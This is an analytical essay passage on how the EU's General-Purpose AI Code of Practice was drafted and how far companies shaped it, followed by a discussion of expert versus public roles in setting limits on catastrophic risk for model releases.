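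The European Commission's AI Office gave the drafting to 13 unpaid outside experts, divided into four working groups. According to the biographies in IEU Monitoring (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. Two law professors handled copyright. Anka Reuel, who had led the 2024 survey of technically infeasible requirements, was a vice-chair. The experts were strong in machine learning and AI policy, but their biographies include very little experience of enforcing rules against companies.

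Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The AI Office's closing letter, which CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces, lists more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and 1,600 responses. None of these participants wrote the text. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that they could answer polls, submit questions, fill in a questionnaire or ask for one of ten speaking slots at each meeting.

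| Version | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages, with performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments; softer copyright duties; illegal discrimination becomes an optional risk |
| Final version | 10 July 2025 | 12 commitments in three chapters; no performance indicators |

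The timetable was tight. The European Commission says the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, and they published the second draft five weeks after the first. At half an hour each, the submissions would have taken one person more than four working weeks to read. The chairs could share the reading, and outside consultants helped summarise the submissions.

That made the consultants' independence important. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, found that all three organisations in the consortium had ties to companies that develop AI models. For example, Microsoft had named one of the three a partner of the year. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. The ties are a good reason to ask what the consultants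 did, but they don't show that the consultants distorted anyone's views.

### Who influenced the text

Developers had workshops with the chairs throughout the process, while civil society groups had one, after the third draft. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that only minor changes were possible by then. The Commission had promised to send everyone the minutes of the developers' workshops, but the investigators' sources said it hadn't. The European Writers' Council called the procedures "flawed and AI-industry favoring" in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

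Stakeholders had other ways to reach the chairs. Alexander Peukert, one of the copyright chairs, met privately with developers and other groups and published a diary of the meetings, according to Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*. MediaLaws therefore goes too far in claiming that stakeholders were never invited to separate meetings. Developers also had a reasonable claim to extra time, because they know their models best and have to carry out the duties. These are good reasons to ask developers what is feasible, but they don't give developers a special claim to decide which harms matter.

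The clearest sign of company influence is the treatment of large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask that it become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. The changes to copyright are harder to attribute to companies. Companies opposed a duty to check whether other people's data sets were lawful, and the final Code dropped it. But Communia (2025), which campaigns for access to creative works, reports that every category of stakeholder had criticised the duty. The law firm Freshfields found that the final copyright chapter replaced "best efforts" with firmer commitments, so not all the late changes weakened the Code.

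Legislators were uneasy too, and several wrote to the Commission about the third draft. Schaake commented on the letter's strong wording about the law's scope (Fortune, 2025). A member of the European Parliament later complained of possible discrepancies between the Code and the Act, and the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, told IAPP that the final text protected important provisions but that developers "obtained important concessions".

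Other observers were more positive. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) said the Code offered valuable lessons for other countries. Partnership on AI, a participant co-founded by technology companies, welcomed the Code as a step towards clear guidance.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 first signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach". No Chinese company was on the list when TechInformed reported the signatures. Meta refused to sign. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on 18 July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and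 went beyond the Act.

### How far the Code met the conditions

The AI Office had planned to appoint someone to coordinate all the working groups, but never did. The chapters ended up in different styles, and the drafters left it unclear whether a company could sign just one. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, had recommended separate codes for intellectual property, transparency and risk, which makes sense because copyright and bioweapons have little in common. Someone who can translate between fields matters more within a chapter, where engineers and lawyers have to agree on what a sentence requires. Commission officials did much of this work, and according to Goethe University, the intensive coordination with them was the main reason the Code was two months late.

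Institutions rather than specialists ended up with the right to block claims. The Commission cleared every draft before publication and had to approve the final Code for it to have legal effect. The companies could refuse to sign, which would have left the Commission with a code that nobody used. A specialist in discrimination law had no comparable power over the list of risks.

Outside review worked well for the first three drafts of the Code, which anyone could read, but less well for the final version. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. The member states' AI Board and the Commission, which had spent months shaping the Code, assessed it three weeks after publication. They accepted its lack of performance indicators, which will make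 it harder for outsiders to tell whether the Code works.

### Whether technologists have too much say

The Code's drafters were mostly technical people, a pattern that worries Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) argues that American officials treat AI policy as a job for technologists, and so neglect economics, law and the many industries that AI affects. By his count, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

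Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress set up to plan a shared computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report explained in detail how to run the resource, but spent only two paragraphs on the problem the resource was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt says an economist would have asked whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of the market, and cites research suggesting it mostly doesn't.

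The example shows how a team's training can determine which questions it investigates. It is less convincing about what the answer should be, because the resource was also for academics and students, who may lack computing power even if start-ups can afford it. Mittelsteadt doesn't say the resource was a bad idea. He wants Congress to stop requiring technical leadership, appoint more experts from other fields, and train existing officials in AI.

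The best reply is that governments with few technical staff have to defer more to outsiders, because they can't check what companies tell them. Few legislators could have disputed Nvidia's claim about tracking chips as Bill Foster did. Reuel and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024 when they called for more technical research and talent in AI governance. Mittelsteadt concedes that most government bodies have too little technical capacity, so the two sides disagree mainly about who should lead.

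Some of what Mittelsteadt calls deference to technologists looks more like deference to powerful companies. He describes the witnesses at Sam Altman's 2023 Senate hearing as three computer scientists, but Christina Montgomery of IBM is a lawyer, Gary Marcus is a psychologist, and Altman was there as the head of OpenAI. Replacing Altman with an economist from OpenAI would have added another discipline without making the advice more independent. Mittelsteadt's criticism is more convincing as an objection to asking engineers to settle economic or legal questions than as an argument about how many engineers officials should hire.

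### The technical and political phases

Even a perfectly balanced team of experts would face questions that no expertise can answer. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) start from a dilemma. If governments leave technical decisions to experts, the public may rebel, but if they consult everyone about everything, they may never decide. Earlier sociologists had shown that people without degrees, such as Cumbrian sheep farmers, can have relevant knowledge. Collins and Evans accept this but ask where participation in technical judgments should stop.

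Collins and Evans would limit participation in the technical phase of a decision, which settles what is true, to people with expertise in the subject, including expertise gained only through experience. In the political phase, they would give a Nobel laureate no more say than any other citizen. The phases can overlap, because politicians usually have to act before scientists agree.

In later work with Martin Weinel, they added that politicians may overrule a technical consensus but must not misrepresent it. Weinel's example is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa defended his government's refusal to give the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV. Mbeki told parliament in 1999 that scientists had found the drug dangerous, although specialists by then broadly agreed that its benefits outweighed its risks. If he had said the country couldn't afford it, voters could have judged his priorities.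 Similarly, a legislature that values open research may allow companies to publish the weights of a model that experts consider risky, but it shouldn't claim that the experts consider the model safe.

### Wynne's and Jasanoff's objections

Brian Wynne, who did the study of the sheep farmers, and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, published replies to Collins and Evans in 2003. Wynne objected that they take the question as given and ask only who is qualified to answer it. Members of the public often dispute the question itself. They may want to know who needs a technology, who will control it, and whether the authorities would admit a mistake. Experts who ask only how large the risk is have already chosen what matters.

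Jasanoff objected that politics partly shapes what counts as expertise. Courts, agencies and legislatures decide whose knowledge counts, and their decisions differ between countries. Citizens therefore need to take part to hold experts to account, even when they have no facts to add.

Wynne had earlier described a British dispute over the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. Around 1980, government advisers judged it safe if workers used it as recommended. Farm workers replied that they often had no protective clothing and had to spray in bad weather. The advisers' finding depended on an untested assumption about working conditions, which the workers knew more about.

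The EU's Code contains a similar choice. Its final version names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A legal argument for leaving out discrimination is that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and simple hiring software can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights. Choosing between these readings took legal skill, but it also meant deciding which harms deserve the most attention, and the 13 appointed experts had no special standing to decide that.

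Wynne and Jasanoff are right that value choices come before the technical phase and continue during it, but this doesn't make every question political. Once people have agreed to ask whether a method removes a person's data from a model, they can't find the answer by voting. Governments can meet much of the objection by debating the question in public before appointing the experts, and by requiring the experts to list the choices built into their estimates. Someone also has to be able to reopen the question, because farm workers may not hear about a committee until it has reported.

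### How much risk of catastrophe a release rule should allow

Suppose a legislature wants to ban the release of any model that carries too high a risk of a disaster killing a million people. Experts can estimate the risk by breaking it into parts. Imagine that 100 people a year would try to use a model to make a dangerous virus, that the model gives each of them an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and that one success in ten would kill a million people. Releasing the model would then add about a 1 in 10,000 risk of such a disaster each year.

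Intelligence analysts know most about the first number, people who test models about the second, and epidemiologists about the third. All three numbers are very uncertain. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million.

Experts' overall forecasts are no more reliable. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. When they asked about the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control AI, the median was 10%, even though an outcome can't be more likely to happen in one particular way than to happen at all.

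Better research could narrow these ranges, but the legislature would still have to decide how much risk to accept. It could start from existing safety rules. 2001 guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. For a disaster that kills a million people, allowing the same average number of deaths a year gives a limit of 1 in 100 million a year.

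Many people think one huge disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites reflect this by requiring an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer. Applying that principle to the British figure gives a limit of about 1 in 2 trillion, which is 20,000 times stricter. Epidemiology and machine learning can't show which limit is right.

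The imaginary model would fail both limits, even on the most optimistic estimate. The legislature might still reject the comparison with a factory, because a model could also save lives. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people is an expected loss of 100 lives a year. If medical researchers thought the model would save 1,000, some people would approve the release, and others would refuse to risk a million lives for any such benefit. Philosophers can point out inconsistencies in either position, and economists can report how people value small risks to themselves, but neither profession has the right to choose for everyone else.

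When the estimate is this uncertain, the legislature must also decide whether developers have to prove that a model is safe or the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, a question that divides people over licensing. Experts can predict that the first rule would stop nearly every capable model and the second very few, but choosing between them means deciding whether it is worse to block a safe model or allow a dangerous one.

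The EU's Code leaves much of this choice to developers, who write their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable, subject to supervision by the AI Office. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the Code gives companies considerable discretion over how they comply, and Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act has made systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. Flexibility is useful while the tests are poor. But developers are badly placed to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they gain from a release while much of the risk falls on other people. It would be better for elected politicians to set the limit, or at least a range, and for experts to work out which tests and safeguards would meet it.

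### What affected people can contribute

Ordinary people can supply evidence for the estimate as well as opinions about the limit. Workers at a water plant know whether they could run the pumps by hand after a cyberattack. Nurses know how long their hospital's protective equipment lasted in the last epidemic. People who build products on open models know what they would lose if companies stopped publishing weights. These facts affect how many people a disaster would kill or what people would lose under a ban, and a model's developer is unlikely to know them.

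The same person often offers both evidence and preferences. During the drafting of the Code, Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council said that companies had used authors' work without asking, and that authors now had to prove it. Investigators can check whether a company copied a particular book, but whether it should have needed permission is a political question. Authors' views on that question count even if they know nothing about how a model is trained.

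Separating factual claims from value judgments helps a government treat each properly. If nurses say that their equipment lasted four days, officials should check the figure, because the nurses could be wrong. Being affected by a problem doesn't make someone's factual claims about it true, as the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for autism showed. But if the nurses say that no medical benefit would justify the risk of a new epidemic, there is nothing to check, and their view counts as much as anyone else's.

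People can also be affected by a decision they have no way to take part in. A virus made with the help of an American model could kill people in Nigeria, who can't vote for the legislators who set the limit. Doctors there could still tell those legislators how quickly Nigerian hospitals would detect an outbreak. But only an international agreement could give Nigeria a say in how much risk its people bear.
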